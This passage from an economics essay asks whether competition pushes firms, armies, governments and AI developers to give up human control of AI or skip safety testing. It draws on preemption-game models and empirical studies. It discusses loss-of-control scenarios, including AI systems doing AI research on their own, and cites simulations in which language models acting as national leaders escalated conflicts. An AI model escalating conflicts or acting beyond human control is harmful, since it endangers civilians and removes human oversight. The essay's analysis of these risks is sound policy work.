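Suppose the first firm to enter pays 100 and the second pays 40, the interest rate is 5%, volatility is 20% and profits have no trend. A firm with no rival would enter when yearly profits reached 9.3, but two rivals both wait until profits reach 18.6. At a profit of 20, entering first is worth 100 and entering second is worth 160. A firm that stays out gives up 5 a year, but each year there is about an 8.3% chance that its rival enters and it gains 60. That chance is also worth about 5 a year, so the firm is indifferent between entering and waiting. If profits stay at 20, it takes six years on average before either firm enters.

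In this model, each firm waits for the other to enter first, rather than for better information about the market, and keeps waiting long after entry has become worthwhile. Dai and colleagues found that this excessive delay destroys a substantial part of the option's value.

*The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, 2003) models a case closer to the choice about AI, because the follower gains knowledge. A project is either good or bad, and two firms receive occasional, unreliable signals about which it is. As soon as one firm invests, both learn the truth. The follower then invests only if the project is good, so only the leader can lose money, but the leader earns more than the follower if the project is good.

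Let $p$ be the probability that the project is good, $I$ the cost of investing, and $U_L$ and $U_F$ what the leader and the follower earn from a good project. For as long as neither firm would rather invest blind alongside the other, leading and following are worth

$$L(p) = p\,U_L - I \qquad F(p) = p\,(U_F - I)$$

The leader always pays the cost $I$, and the follower pays it only when the project is good. Leading and following are worth the same when the probability that the project is good is $p = I/(U_L - U_F + I)$, where $U_L$ and $U_F$ are what the leader and the follower earn from a good project. If the cost is 100, the leader earns 400 and the follower earns 200, this probability is one in three. Each firm would rather go second when the probability is lower than this and lead when it is higher. If the follower earned 350, firms would prefer to go second until the project was about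 67% likely to be good.

Thijssen and colleagues found that good news can turn a waiting contest between two firms into a race. Neither firm invests while the prospects look doubtful, but after enough favourable signals, each tries to invest first. This kind of restraint is weakest when confidence is high, whether or not that confidence is justified.

The threat of a future race can also shorten the waiting contest that comes before it. In *Quick or Persistent?* (Steg and Thijssen, 2018), two firms share an unprofitable market, and either can pay to move to a new one, which leaves each with a market to itself. Profits in both markets vary at random, so sometimes staying is better and sometimes moving is. A firm that waits too long may end up in a race at a bad time, so it has a reason to move earlier than it would without that threat, even while it would still prefer the other firm to move.

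Going second is attractive in these models because the follower can learn from the leader's mistake without being harmed by it. A company that watches a rival's AI deployment go wrong may have this advantage. In the earlier example, neither government could avoid the harm by letting the other go first, because both lost 80 if the system was untrustworthy, whichever one had ceded control.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

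Firms in a patent race usually keep their results secret. In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) studied how this secrecy affects when firms patent. In their model, each of two firms makes advances at random moments, and each advance raises the value of its invention. A firm can stop and patent what it has, or continue in the hope of something better. It can see its own progress, but all it knows about its rival is that the rival hasn't patented anything yet.

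Each firm patents once its invention is worth more than a certain threshold. This threshold falls over time because the rival has probably achieved little at the start, but a rival that is still in the race later has probably made progress and may be one advance away from patenting.

The value at which a firm stops waiting can fall a long way. Suppose each firm makes about one advance a year, and the values of these advances are exponentially distributed with a mean of 1. The interest rate is 10%, research costs nothing, and the loser gets nothing. If payoffs are roughly proportional to the invention's value, a firm with no rival would wait until its invention was worth 10. Two firms that cannot see each other's progress start with a threshold only slightly below 10, which then drifts down towards 0.9.

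If both firms could see each other's progress, they would stop by the time their two inventions together were worth 1.8, an average of 0.9 each. They would reach that level at once. Firms whose progress is hidden undercut each other more slowly and approach it only gradually, because neither can tell how close the other is to patenting. Hopenhayn and Squintani add that when results are likely to leak, firms may hurry to patent less significant inventions.

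Secrecy slows this race but doesn't end it. Hopenhayn and Squintani proved that when each firm's payoff depends only on its own progress, rivals still stop too early compared with a team that pools its information and shares the proceeds. Secrecy also protects less over time, because firms worry more about a hidden rival with each year that passes. It would help most early in a contest and least near the end, when the inventions are most advanced.

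### What property developers did

Bulan and colleagues found that uncertainty delays building less when developers face rivals. They studied 1,214 condominium developments built in Vancouver between 1979 and 1998. For each month, they estimated how likely a developer was to start building on a still-undeveloped site. They compared this with how unpredictable apartment prices were in the neighbourhood at the time, controlling for the price level, interest rates and project size.

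The 13% drop in building after a one-standard-deviation rise in volatility was about as large as the effect of a 9% fall in prices. The drop could mean that developers valued the option to wait, but many were small local firms that may simply have disliked risk. The number of rivals helps to separate the two explanations, since a cautious developer has no obvious reason to mind risk less when more competitors are nearby.

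Bulan and colleagues counted as a project's potential competitors the other buildings that developers later put up within one or two kilometres. The average site had 23 within one kilometre over the following four years. At such a site, a rise in volatility cut the chance of building by 13%, but the same rise cut it by only 9% at a site with 50% more competitors. For the 5% of projects with the most competitors, volatility had virtually no effect. Apart from weakening the effect of volatility, the number of competitors had little influence on the timing of construction.

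This counts against Novy-Marx's exception, at least in crowded neighbourhoods. The effect appeared with every way of counting competitors, though its statistical significance ranged from the 1% to the 10% level. The count is imperfect because it relies on buildings that nobody had started at the time, so a developer could only have guessed at the number. Most projects also belonged to separate shell companies, so some apparent competitors may have had the same owner. The study also cannot show whether developers feared that somebody would build first or expected lower profits from waiting for some other reason.

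### Races in the laboratory

*Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2008) reports an experiment in which 72 students played an investment game on computers. Each player watched the value of an investment move up and down, starting at 50, and could invest at any moment by pressing a key. The opportunity could vanish without warning. A player who invested received the value minus a private cost, drawn at random between 50 and 80. Players spent ten rounds alone, then 25 rounds in groups of three where only the first to invest received a payoff, and then another ten rounds alone.

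| | Slower growth, lower chance of vanishing | Faster growth, higher chance of vanishing |
|---|---|---|
| Investing when the value should exceed the cost by, if alone | 80% | 50% |
| Median value at investment, playing alone | about 87 | about 80 |
| Median value at investment, in groups of three | about 66 or 67 | about 66 or 67 |

Players waited much less when they had rivals. When they played alone, they waited longer in the version where waiting was worth more, but that difference disappeared in groups, as the theory predicts. The player with the lowest cost won about 80% of the time.

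Players still waited somewhat, because they did not know each other's costs and each could hope to have the lowest. But they waited less with practice. In rounds where the investment's value rose high enough to reveal nearly everyone's choice, players at first waited for a profit of 7 or 8 points before investing. After 25 rounds, this had fallen to about 4 points in one version and below 3 in the other, according to Anderson and colleagues' estimates.

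The game was close to the worst case for waiting. The losers got nothing, and the computer regrouped players every round, so they could not build trust. Players also could not learn by waiting whether the investment was sound; they were uncertain only about how far its value would rise. The experiment confirms that a winner-takes-all race destroys most of the value of waiting, but it does not test whether players with more to lose would hold back together, as in Weeds's model.

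In *War of Attrition*, Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010) ran 3,800 laboratory waiting contests over which of two firms would leave an overcrowded market. The less efficient firm tended to leave, and the timing was surprisingly close to the theory's predictions. The result suggests that people understand the incentive to outlast a rival, although leaving a market is different from being the first to try a risky technology.

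### Races in science

Scientists compete to publish first, but their projects are usually better when given more time. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied this trade-off in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A public archive, the Protein Data Bank, records when researchers finish each structure and how well it fits the experimental data. That fit is a measure of quality that does not depend on whether other scientists find the result interesting.

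Hill and Stein used what researchers knew about a protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would attract. Projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be part of a race than projects at the 10th percentile. Researchers also finished them more than two months faster, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

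The result changed little when Hill and Stein controlled for complexity, which they did because important proteins may be harder to solve. They also compared ordinary laboratories with federally funded groups whose mission was to fill gaps in the archive. These groups cared less about being first, and only about 20% of their structures ever appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80% of the others. The link between potential and low quality was weaker in the federally funded groups, though it should have been equally strong in both if difficulty explained the poor quality. In a survey experiment covering several fields, researchers who were led to expect more competition planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

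The comparison is persuasive, though the two kinds of group may differ in other ways, and survey answers may not match what people do. The rush happened even though the field was secretive and researchers could not see how far their rivals had got. Hopenhayn and Squintani's theory allows for this, since secrecy only makes a race slower than it would be if rivals could see each other's progress.

Rivals are not always patient, even when a follower has quite good prospects. Scientists race to publish, although the prize is not winner-takes-all. Hill and Stein (2023) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work at all, although the winners received more attention.

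Later work made up most of the lost quality, usually through a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the rushed protein structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Researchers could try again because the proteins were still available, but an irreversible mistake in ceding control to AI could not be corrected this way.

| Condition | Effect on waiting | Strength of the evidence |
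|---|---|---|
| Rivals react so fast that going first gains little | Both can wait, sometimes longer than a firm with no rival, but a race is also possible | Theory only |
| One rival is much stronger, or too far ahead to overtake | The stronger one can wait almost as if alone | Theory only |
| Rivals' opportunities are not close substitutes | Waiting keeps its value | Theory; the Vancouver data point the other way where competitors are many |
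| The second mover saves money or learns from the first | Firms wait, often too long, and good news can start a race | Theory, with indirect laboratory support from contests over market exit |
| Rivals cannot see each other's progress | Firms wait longer at first, then less and less | Theory; scientists in a secretive field still rushed |
| None of these, and the first mover takes all or most of the prize | Most of the value of waiting disappears | Good laboratory evidence, and consistent field evidence from property and science |

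## Are firms, armies and governments that delegate to AI in such a race?

Whether a company is in a race to delegate to AI depends on what it loses by waiting. A company that loses a patent race cannot win the patent later. But a company that keeps people in charge of its purchasing while a competitor hands the job to AI can adopt a similar system next year if the competitor's works well, though its costs may be higher this year.

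A rival's move can hurt someone who waits in three ways. The rival can take a prize that nobody can win back, which is preemption in the strict sense. It can cut its own costs, so that everyone else loses more for each further year they wait. Or it can cede control in a way that ends human control for everybody, including those who chose to keep it. In the last case human control is a *common option*, a choice that any one player can end for all. In the first two cases it is a *private option*, which a rival's move only makes less valuable to its holder.

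The earlier example of two governments combined a winner-takes-all prize with a shared disaster. Separating the prize from the disaster, with the same probabilities and payoffs, gives three quite different games.

| What a rival's move does | Rival waits: wait | Rival waits: move | Rival moves: wait | Rival moves: move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the whole prize | 27 | 28 | 0 | −2 |
| Costs those who wait 15 in the meantime | 54 | 28 | 39 | 28 |
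| Ends control for everyone if the system is untrustworthy | 54 | 28 | 22 | 28 |

In the first two rows, each government suffers only from its own mistakes. In the last two rows, each can get the full 100 whatever the other does.

When the rival would take the prize, a government wants to be the one that moves. When the rival's move only lowers the payoff from waiting, the government should still wait as long as the reduction is less than 26. With a common option, the best choice is to copy the rival. Waiting together is worth 54, but once the other government has moved, holding back gives no protection against the disaster and only delays the benefit.

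Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues (2010), in *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty: A Synthesis*, describe how economists first added competitors to option models. In these models, entry that a firm can foresee acts like a higher payout rate, which is the yearly loss from waiting, while entry at a random moment is a risk of a sudden drop in profit. The two can affect the firm in much the same way. In Pindyck's standard case, doubling the payout rate lowers the project value that triggers investment from 2 times the project's cost to 1.4 times, and a 10% yearly chance that a rival takes the whole opportunity lowers it to about 1.5 times.

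Rivals try to move before each other only if moving earlier takes the prize from someone else. A firm that adopts AI to save on wages saves roughly the same amount whether it is the first to do so or the tenth, so it has no such reason to hurry.

The number of rivals also has a different effect in the two cases. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues report a model by Bouis and others in which the first of three firms to enter a market does so later than the first of two, though still earlier than a monopolist, because the early monopoly is worth less if two more firms are waiting to end it. With a common option, each additional holder increases the risk of losing it. If two governments each had an independent 1% chance a year of ending human control for everyone, human control would have an 82% chance of lasting ten years. With ten such governments, the chance would be 37%.

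### Firms: waiting gets more expensive

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies which insist on strict human oversight will be at a serious disadvantage and may become uncompetitive. They expect that AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and resources. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also pay social contributions and follow labour law for human workers, but face few equivalent costs for AI.

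Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe where this could lead in *Superintelligence Strategy*, under the heading "Erosion of Control". Once AI systems set the pace of business, a company needs more AI to keep up, first for emails, then for projects, and later for whole departments and supply chains. Eventually, switching the systems off would be like switching off the power grid. Nobody intends to give up authority, but each step saves time or money.

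Both accounts are arguments about the future and offer no data. They mostly describe how waiting to delegate puts firms at a growing disadvantage, and neither depends on one company taking something that its competitors can never get. But a growing disadvantage can still make firms delegate more than they would if they decided together.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, show how this works for jobs. Each of $N$ identical firms decides what share of its tasks to automate. Automating a task saves the firm an amount $s$, but the worker who loses the job then spends less, which costs the industry $\ell$ in sales. Because the firms share the market equally, the one that automates bears only $\ell/N$ of that loss. Let $k$ measure how quickly further tasks become harder to automate. As long as the answers lie between zero and one, the share that each firm automates, and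 the share that would give all of them the highest profits, are

$$\alpha_{\text{competing}} = \frac{s - \ell/N}{k} \qquad\qquad \alpha_{\text{together}} = \frac{s - \ell}{k}$$

In the paper's illustration, AI costs 30% of the wage it replaces, so $s$ is 70% of the wage, and $\ell$ is 35% of the wage. If $k$ equals the wage, a monopolist automates 35% of its tasks, two firms automate about 53% each, and ten firms automate about 67% each. Grenadier's firms built too early for the same reason, as each bore only its own share of the fall in price.

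The firms choose once, at the same time, and each automates too much whatever the others do, so this is not preemption. A rival's restraint therefore gives a firm no reason to hold back, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that no voluntary agreement among the firms would enforce itself. Their model has no uncertainty, so it cannot be used to estimate how much firms would lose by not waiting to learn more. It also leaves out any harm from losing human control, but the same arithmetic would apply to any harm that falls on everyone while the saving goes to one firm.

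Lost skills could be a harm of that kind. A company that dismissed its experts can hire new ones as long as other companies still train them, so a single firm may be able to reverse its delegation even if the whole industry cannot.

Competition can also make it hard for one firm to go back to human judgment. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) models investment firms that can trade using AI or human judgment. As more of them adopt AI, their trades become alike and the advantage of using it shrinks. In equilibrium, the last firm to adopt AI gains nothing from it, but would lose money by returning to slower human methods.

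### Fear of falling behind, or expected gain?

Surveys suggest that most executives adopt AI because they expect it to pay, although pressure also influences them. In a survey reported in BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), 640 chief executives chose the statement that best described how they felt about investing in AI.

| Region | Confident that AI will pay off | Pressured to act or risk falling behind |
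|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 44% | 26% |
| United States | 52% | 23% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain | 61% | 19% |
| Middle East and Africa | 63% | 15% |
| Japan | 70% | 20% |
| Greater China | 73% | 8% |
| India | 76% | 3% |

BCG advises companies on adopting AI, and chief executives may prefer to call themselves confident. The question also made them choose one feeling, though they may have had both. In another survey of chief executives, reported by APMdigest, 64% said that the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. Only a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the expected return.

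Experiments are better evidence, because they change what firms believe about their rivals and then measure what the firms plan to do. In *Innovation without borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues surveyed 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries in late 2025. On average, firms' estimates of the share of similar companies in their own country that had invested in AI were 14 percentage points too low. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the firms the true figures. Those firms then planned to put 10.1% of their investment into AI, compared with 8.3% for the rest.

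Baumann and colleagues found that firms raised the AI share of their planned investment by 0.57 points for each extra percentage point of domestic competitors they expected to invest in AI. Expected investment by foreign firms had no significant effect. Firms may have feared falling behind, or they may have taken their competitors' investment as a sign that AI is useful. The response was stronger in less concentrated markets, which fits the fear explanation.

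A similar experiment with about 3,000 Italian firms gives less clear evidence of fear. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, found that news of competitors' adoption made firms 6.7 percentage points more likely to plan to use robots. It had no significant effect on their plans for AI, though the study was too small to rule out a modest one. The effect on robot plans was, if anything, larger in concentrated markets, which suggests that firms were partly learning from each other.

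More direct evidence suggests that adopters make waiting costlier for others. Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, told German firms how common AI was in their industry. In response, firms already using AI cut their prices. Those that had not yet adopted it became more optimistic about their business, which suggests they were not panicking. In Italy, *The economic impact of artificial intelligence evidence from Italian firms* (2026) found that AI raised productivity and profits, and that adopters expected to raise their prices by less than other firms did.

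Most of these studies measure spending on AI or use of it, and a firm can do a lot of both while people still make the decisions. BCG also cites a 2025 survey, run with *MIT Sloan Management Review*, in which 10% of organisations said their AI systems had decision-making authority to a large extent, and 35% expected them to within three years. The 35% figure is a forecast by managers, but the survey suggests that the delegation Kulveit and colleagues worry about is still at an early stage in most companies.

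### Do early adopters stay ahead?

If the first firms to use AI gained a lead that nobody could close, ordinary business would look more like a patent race. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) studies how adopting remote work affected firms' later use of generative AI. It suggests that a lasting productivity gap may open between leaders and laggards, because adopting one technology can make the next easier to adopt.

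So far, it is hard to tell a lead that AI created from one that already existed. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) found that the first American public companies to adopt ChatGPT for business were larger and more highly valued than the average firm. AI could widen that gap, but according to the study, rapid adoption should not be taken as proof that productivity has been transformed. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their own firm over the past three years.

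Adopting AI early has also been expensive. American banks that adopted generative AI were already strong performers, but *The Innovation Tax* (2026) estimates that adoption itself cut their return on equity by an average of 4.28 percentage points. The paper treats this as the upfront cost of an investment that may pay off later. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in American manufacturing, where industrial AI lowered productivity and profits at first, especially at older businesses, and brought gains only later.

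These findings can support either starting early or waiting. A firm that starts early bears larger losses, but if every firm has to go through the bad years, one that starts late will also reach the good years late. The choice depends on whether latecomers can avoid some of those losses. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) offers some evidence that they can. It compared firms that hired AI specialists in 2016 and 2017 with firms that did not. As their fields became readier for AI, the late adopters got significantly more out of their AI capability, but the early adopters did not. The comparison is only suggestive, because firms that adopt early may differ in other ways.

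BCG's *The Second Mover Advantage* makes the commercial case for being neither first nor last. Second movers can buy mature technology after its price has fallen sharply. The last to invest pay about the same but get no advantage, because their competitors already have the technology. BCG uses this to argue for investing now. But a company that ends up level with its competitors has not permanently lost a prize, and it has had more time to see what went wrong elsewhere. Tewari's point that a late adopter can get all of next year's improvement also favours waiting.

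Competition can weaken the reason to hurry. Smit and Ankum (1993), in *A Real Options and Game-Theoretic Approach to Corporate Investment Strategy Under Competition*, compare two versions of a project that costs 500. If competitors will gradually enter and erode its profits, investing now gains 24 and the option to wait is worth 28, so the firm should wait. If the firm has the market to itself, investing now gains 63, so it should invest. There could likewise be less reason to hurry for an AI advantage that competitors will soon copy.

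A company might also keep people in charge because customers prefer it. This is plausible where mistakes are serious, as in medicine or law, but it is the weakest part of the case for waiting. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) studied a software company whose managers believed strongly in keeping humans in the loop. One interviewee said that customers and partners, as well as competitors, were asking why the company did not "just give it full speed". The company held back because of compliance and security. This is weak evidence because it comes from one company, but the customers there were adding to the pressure to delegate.

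Most firms, then, can still adopt AI later, but competition makes them lose more by waiting, so they wait less. Competition is more like a true race in markets where an early lead helps a firm get further ahead, for example because the leader collects data that nobody else can get.

### Armed forces: the argument from speed

A military commander has less room to fall behind. If an incoming missile will hit in 90 seconds and an officer needs two minutes to approve a response, a defence that requires the officer's approval will act too late. An army facing an opponent that decides at machine speed therefore has a reason to remove human approval, even if it trusts its own system less than it trusts its officers. Hendrycks and colleagues say a modern force without AI would be outmatched, which effectively forces governments to rely on automated defences.

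Current American military plans use AI as an assistant. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe the Pentagon's strategy for joint command and control, which has three parts: sense, make sense and act. AI is used mainly in the second part, to organise and analyse incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. The strategy also aims to include nuclear command, control and communications. Defence contractors already sell systems that assign tasks to drones and propose step-by-step plans for attacking a target.

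A commander who can reject an AI's proposals has not ceded control. But the faster the proposals arrive, the less time the commander has to examine each one, so the commander may rarely be able to use that right.

The speed argument is strongest during a battle, because an army cannot refight a battle it has lost. In peacetime, a slower army can still catch up, so a rival's progress mostly makes waiting more dangerous. Unlike firms in a preemption game, an army can also build and test an automatic mode, train its crews to work without it, and leave it switched off. This preparation keeps the decision open, but only if the crews keep their skills and the army can tell in time that it needs the system. In a crisis, both sides would also be under pressure to switch over before the other did.

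The AI systems might also decide badly. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations from 2024 in which five language models, acting as national leaders, all tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly. Those models are now old, and the results may not carry over to a real war. But an army that delegates to act faster also gives up time in which a person might have stopped an escalation, and civilians on both sides would suffer from that mistake.

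How much a country could gain by automating first is in dispute. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or keep systems offline, and the attacker could never test its plan in real conditions. Even a state with a huge conventional advantage could not safely invade a nuclear rival that it had no safe way to disarm.

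If Fearon is right, the advantage of going first is smaller than talk of a race implies, at least among nuclear powers. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, adds that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expects its rival to gain a decisive weapon may still rush, like the firms in Lambrecht and Perraudin's model, or even attack first.

### Governments: two very different decisions

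Governments have no competitors in most of what they do. If one country lets AI decide welfare claims, its neighbour can still do so later. In the meantime, the neighbour can keep its own officials, watch for mistakes and copy what works. If the system is good, the neighbour will pay more by waiting, but its welfare office won't lose its work to another state. The single decision-maker's reasons for waiting therefore apply almost in full to this kind of delegation.

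Pressure may come from inside the country instead. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people with AI to use their growing wealth to influence law and public opinion, which would make it harder for a state to protect human workers or its own independence. A government could then lose some of its freedom to wait even if no foreign rival has moved. Unlike firms, however, governments write the tax and labour laws that help determine what human oversight costs.

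The race for military and technological dominance is different. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a state that lets AI systems do AI research entirely on their own, which they call *intelligence recursion*. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if the overall gain were only tenfold, the state would make a decade of progress in a year. They think the resulting lead could last for years, or indefinitely.

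Here the rivals are few, and the first to succeed might take a prize that nobody could win back. Hendrycks and colleagues say that people who lost control would have no way to return to a safer arrangement. They consider losing control the most likely outcome of starting the process at full speed with today's safeguards, and say that one state's failure would endanger every other. Each state could therefore lose its private option if a rival moves first, but human control is also a common option because all states share the risk of failure.

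Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in this position would accept a risk of disaster above 10% if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. By comparison, they note that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Their claim that the lead would last is a conjecture, and a rival could shorten it by stealing or copying the system or sabotaging the project. But a state that believed the lead would last would have the strongest reason to move early. So would the companies building the systems, which are much closer to this race than the firms that buy from them.

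## Do competing developers still test before they deploy?

AI developers that wait before releasing a system mostly use the time to test it. A delay of a few months lets a developer look for faults, and change or cancel the release if it finds any. Competition may lead a developer to release its system before it finishes testing, or to do nothing and let a competitor find out whether systems of that kind are safe.

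### What there is to learn by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines how fast a whole economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be dangerous. In the main example, a planner with no rivals initially believes there is a 20% chance that the technology has disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology at that point cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the planner's estimate of the risk, which falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The planner therefore adopts the technology first in the sectors where the damage would be smallest, moves slowly at first and then faster, and completes adoption in about 40 years.

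If the technology improves by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, the planner should take almost 60 years to adopt it, because the damage grows with the technology's power and because more of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices little of it. The result reverses if the possible damage is small. Private firms adopt too early, since each counts only the harm it would bear itself.

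In this model the planner learns at the same rate whether or not anybody uses the technology. Gans (2024) shows in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that the results depend heavily on this assumption. Some harms, such as the effect of a new social media algorithm on behaviour, may appear only when many people use a system.

Suppose full use of an AI system brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 40% chance that the system is harmful and also causes damage of 3 in each period. One period of use has an expected value of $1 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.2$, so a planner who could learn nothing would not use it. But in Gans's model, full use also reveals whether the system is harmful. If the planner can then withdraw it, and the discount factor is 0.9, the second period is worth $0.9 \times 0.6 \times 1 = 0.54$. This exceeds the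 expected loss of 0.2 in the first period, so the planner should adopt the system at once.

If the planner can't withdraw the system, it should not deploy at all when the probability of harm is 40%. At 35%, it should start at a little under half of full scale, and at 30%, at about 60%. A larger trial is more likely to reveal the harm, but it also leaves more harm that the planner can't undo.

### Two developers who can test or deploy

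*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) allows for both ways of learning and adds a competitor. Two developers each have a new system, and the two systems are equally likely to be unsafe. Each developer can deploy in the first period, or run tests then and decide in the second period whether to deploy. A safe system earns a profit in every period of use. An unsafe one causes an accident as soon as it is deployed, and its developer pays for part of the damage.

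Deployment shows everyone for certain whether a system is safe, and the developer can withdraw an unsafe one without further loss. Testing never rejects a safe system, but it may miss a fault, and each developer keeps its test results to itself.

The risks of the two systems are correlated, because developers build most AI systems in similar ways. A developer that has had a safe system on the market since the first period keeps more than half of the market when the other developer's system arrives. Choi and colleagues say going first gives this advantage because early users supply data that improves the system, customers find it costly to switch, and a better model helps its developer build the next one. They acknowledge that the data advantage may be weak in some markets.

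The simplest case is a test that never misses a fault, so that nobody needs to deploy early in order to learn. Let $k$ be the share of the market that the early developer keeps and $\delta$ the weight of the second period relative to the first. Measured in units of one period's profit for a sole seller, the gain from getting in first is

$$\text{preemption gain} = \delta \left(k - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \times \Pr(\text{both systems are safe})$$

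A developer compares this gain with the loss it expects from deploying an untested system in the first period. If the gain is larger, the developer deploys early whatever its rival does. If the gain is less than half the loss, it always tests first. In between, it does whatever it expects its rival to do.

### A numerical case

Suppose a safe system earns a sole seller 100 per period, an accident costs the developer 100, and each system is unsafe with probability 0.55. The early developer keeps 80% of the market, and both periods count equally.

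A developer with no rival would test first, because it would expect $0.45 \times 100 = 45$ from testing first and $0.45 \times 200 - 0.55 \times 100 = 35$ from deploying at once. It would deploy at once only if the test detected fewer than about 82% of unsafe systems, in which case one period of real use would be the better test, as in Gans's model.

With two developers and the perfect test, each one's expected profit is as follows.

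| Risks of the two systems | Rival tests: test | Rival tests: deploy | Rival deploys: test | Rival deploys: deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 34.9 | 31.0 | 28.8 | 29.9 |
| Identical | 22.5 | 26.0 | 9.0 | 17.5 |

When the risks are identical, each developer does better by deploying early, whatever the other does. Both therefore deploy early and get 17.5 each, although each would have got 22.5 if both had tested. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. Testing would have prevented every accident, but without it there is a 55% chance that both developers release an unsafe system.

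Similar technologies strengthen the incentive to deploy early because a head start is valuable only if the rival's system also turns out to be safe. If the rival's system is unsafe, a developer would have the market to itself even without deploying early. The chance that both systems are safe is about 20% if their risks are unrelated and 45% if they are identical, which raises the preemption gain from 6.1 to 13.5. Deploying alone in the first period carries an expected loss of 10. With these numbers, testing stops being an equilibrium once the correlation is above about 0.53, where 0 means unrelated risks and 1 means identical ones.

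If the developers' risks are unrelated, there are two possible equilibria. Both developers test if each expects the other to, and both deploy if each expects the other to deploy, because deploying is then slightly better than testing, at 29.9 against 28.8. Choi and colleagues attribute this second equilibrium to the fear of missing out, and find that it makes races possible in many more cases.

In this example, the fear arises because a developer's expected loss from deploying early falls from 10 to 5 when its rival also deploys, since each then has half the customers and loses half as much from an accident. That assumption is reasonable for faults that harm users one at a time. If a single release could cause the whole catastrophe, a rival's release would not reduce the expected loss from a developer's own, and this reason to follow the rival would disappear.

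### Too little early deployment

Real tests miss faults, and then the opposite problem can arise. If the early developer again keeps 80% of the market and an accident costs it one period's profit, the conditions in the paper give these ranges:

| Chance that a system is unsafe | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | Nothing, from the developers' point of view: deploying at once is best for both |
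| 50% to 62% | A race to the bottom |
| 62% to 73% | Too little early deployment |
| Above 73% | Nothing: both hold back, as they would if they decided together |

Each problem arises only for some combinations of test accuracy and similarity between the systems. The table assumes that the developers settle on the equilibrium that is better for both. If they don't, fear of missing out can cause a race in the third row as well.

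As the risk rises, early deployment costs more, and the gain from preemption shrinks because it is less likely that both systems are safe. Racing therefore stops being worthwhile. But developers would still learn more from deployment than from an unreliable test, so they might earn more together if one of them tried the technology, although each would prefer that the other did it.

Suppose the two systems carry identical risks, each is 65% likely to be unsafe, and a test detects 70% of unsafe systems. If both developers deploy at once, each expects a payoff of 2.5. If both test first, each expects only 0.9. But if one deploys alone, it expects to lose 2, while the other watches, copies the success or avoids the failure, and expects to gain 7. Both therefore test first. The larger the first-mover advantage, the more likely they are to race to deploy instead.

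This is too little deployment only if the aim is to maximise the developers' profits. In the same example, deploying at once has a 65% chance of causing an accident, while testing first reduces the chance to about 33%. Testing first is better for society if the damage from an accident exceeds about 1.1 times what a safe system is worth to developers and consumers together in one period. More generally, Choi and colleagues prove that society is best off when nobody deploys in the first period, provided the damage is large enough and the two periods count about equally. So when an accident could be catastrophic, the race to deploy is the concern, and mutual hesitation may even help.

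### If nobody can withdraw the system

These results depend on developers being able to withdraw an unsafe system after one period. Choi and colleagues note that if developers cannot do this, deploying early has no value as a source of information, because they cannot act on what they learn.

In the numerical case with identical risks, suppose that an unsafe system stays in use and costs its developer another 100 in the second period. Each developer now gets −10 if both deploy, and a developer that deploys alone gets −29. A developer that tests gets 9 if its rival deploys and 22.5 if it doesn't, so both test rather than race to deploy. In the 65% example, deploying together would now cost each developer 30, so holding back is now also best for their joint profits.

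Irreversibility thus makes developers more careful, but only to the extent that they pay for the lasting harm. If the developer paid 50 per period instead of 100, its expected profits would match the bottom row of the earlier table. Both developers would again deploy early, and the harm would be permanent.

Choi and colleagues also suggest public support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because easier access to alternatives would reduce the advantage of going first. This remedy looks less attractive when being able to withdraw a model matters. A developer cannot recall downloaded copies, so an unsafe open-weight release would be close to the irreversible case. Choi and colleagues also recommend wider access to computing power and data, so that researchers try more varied approaches and fewer systems share the same faults.

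### States that learn while they wait

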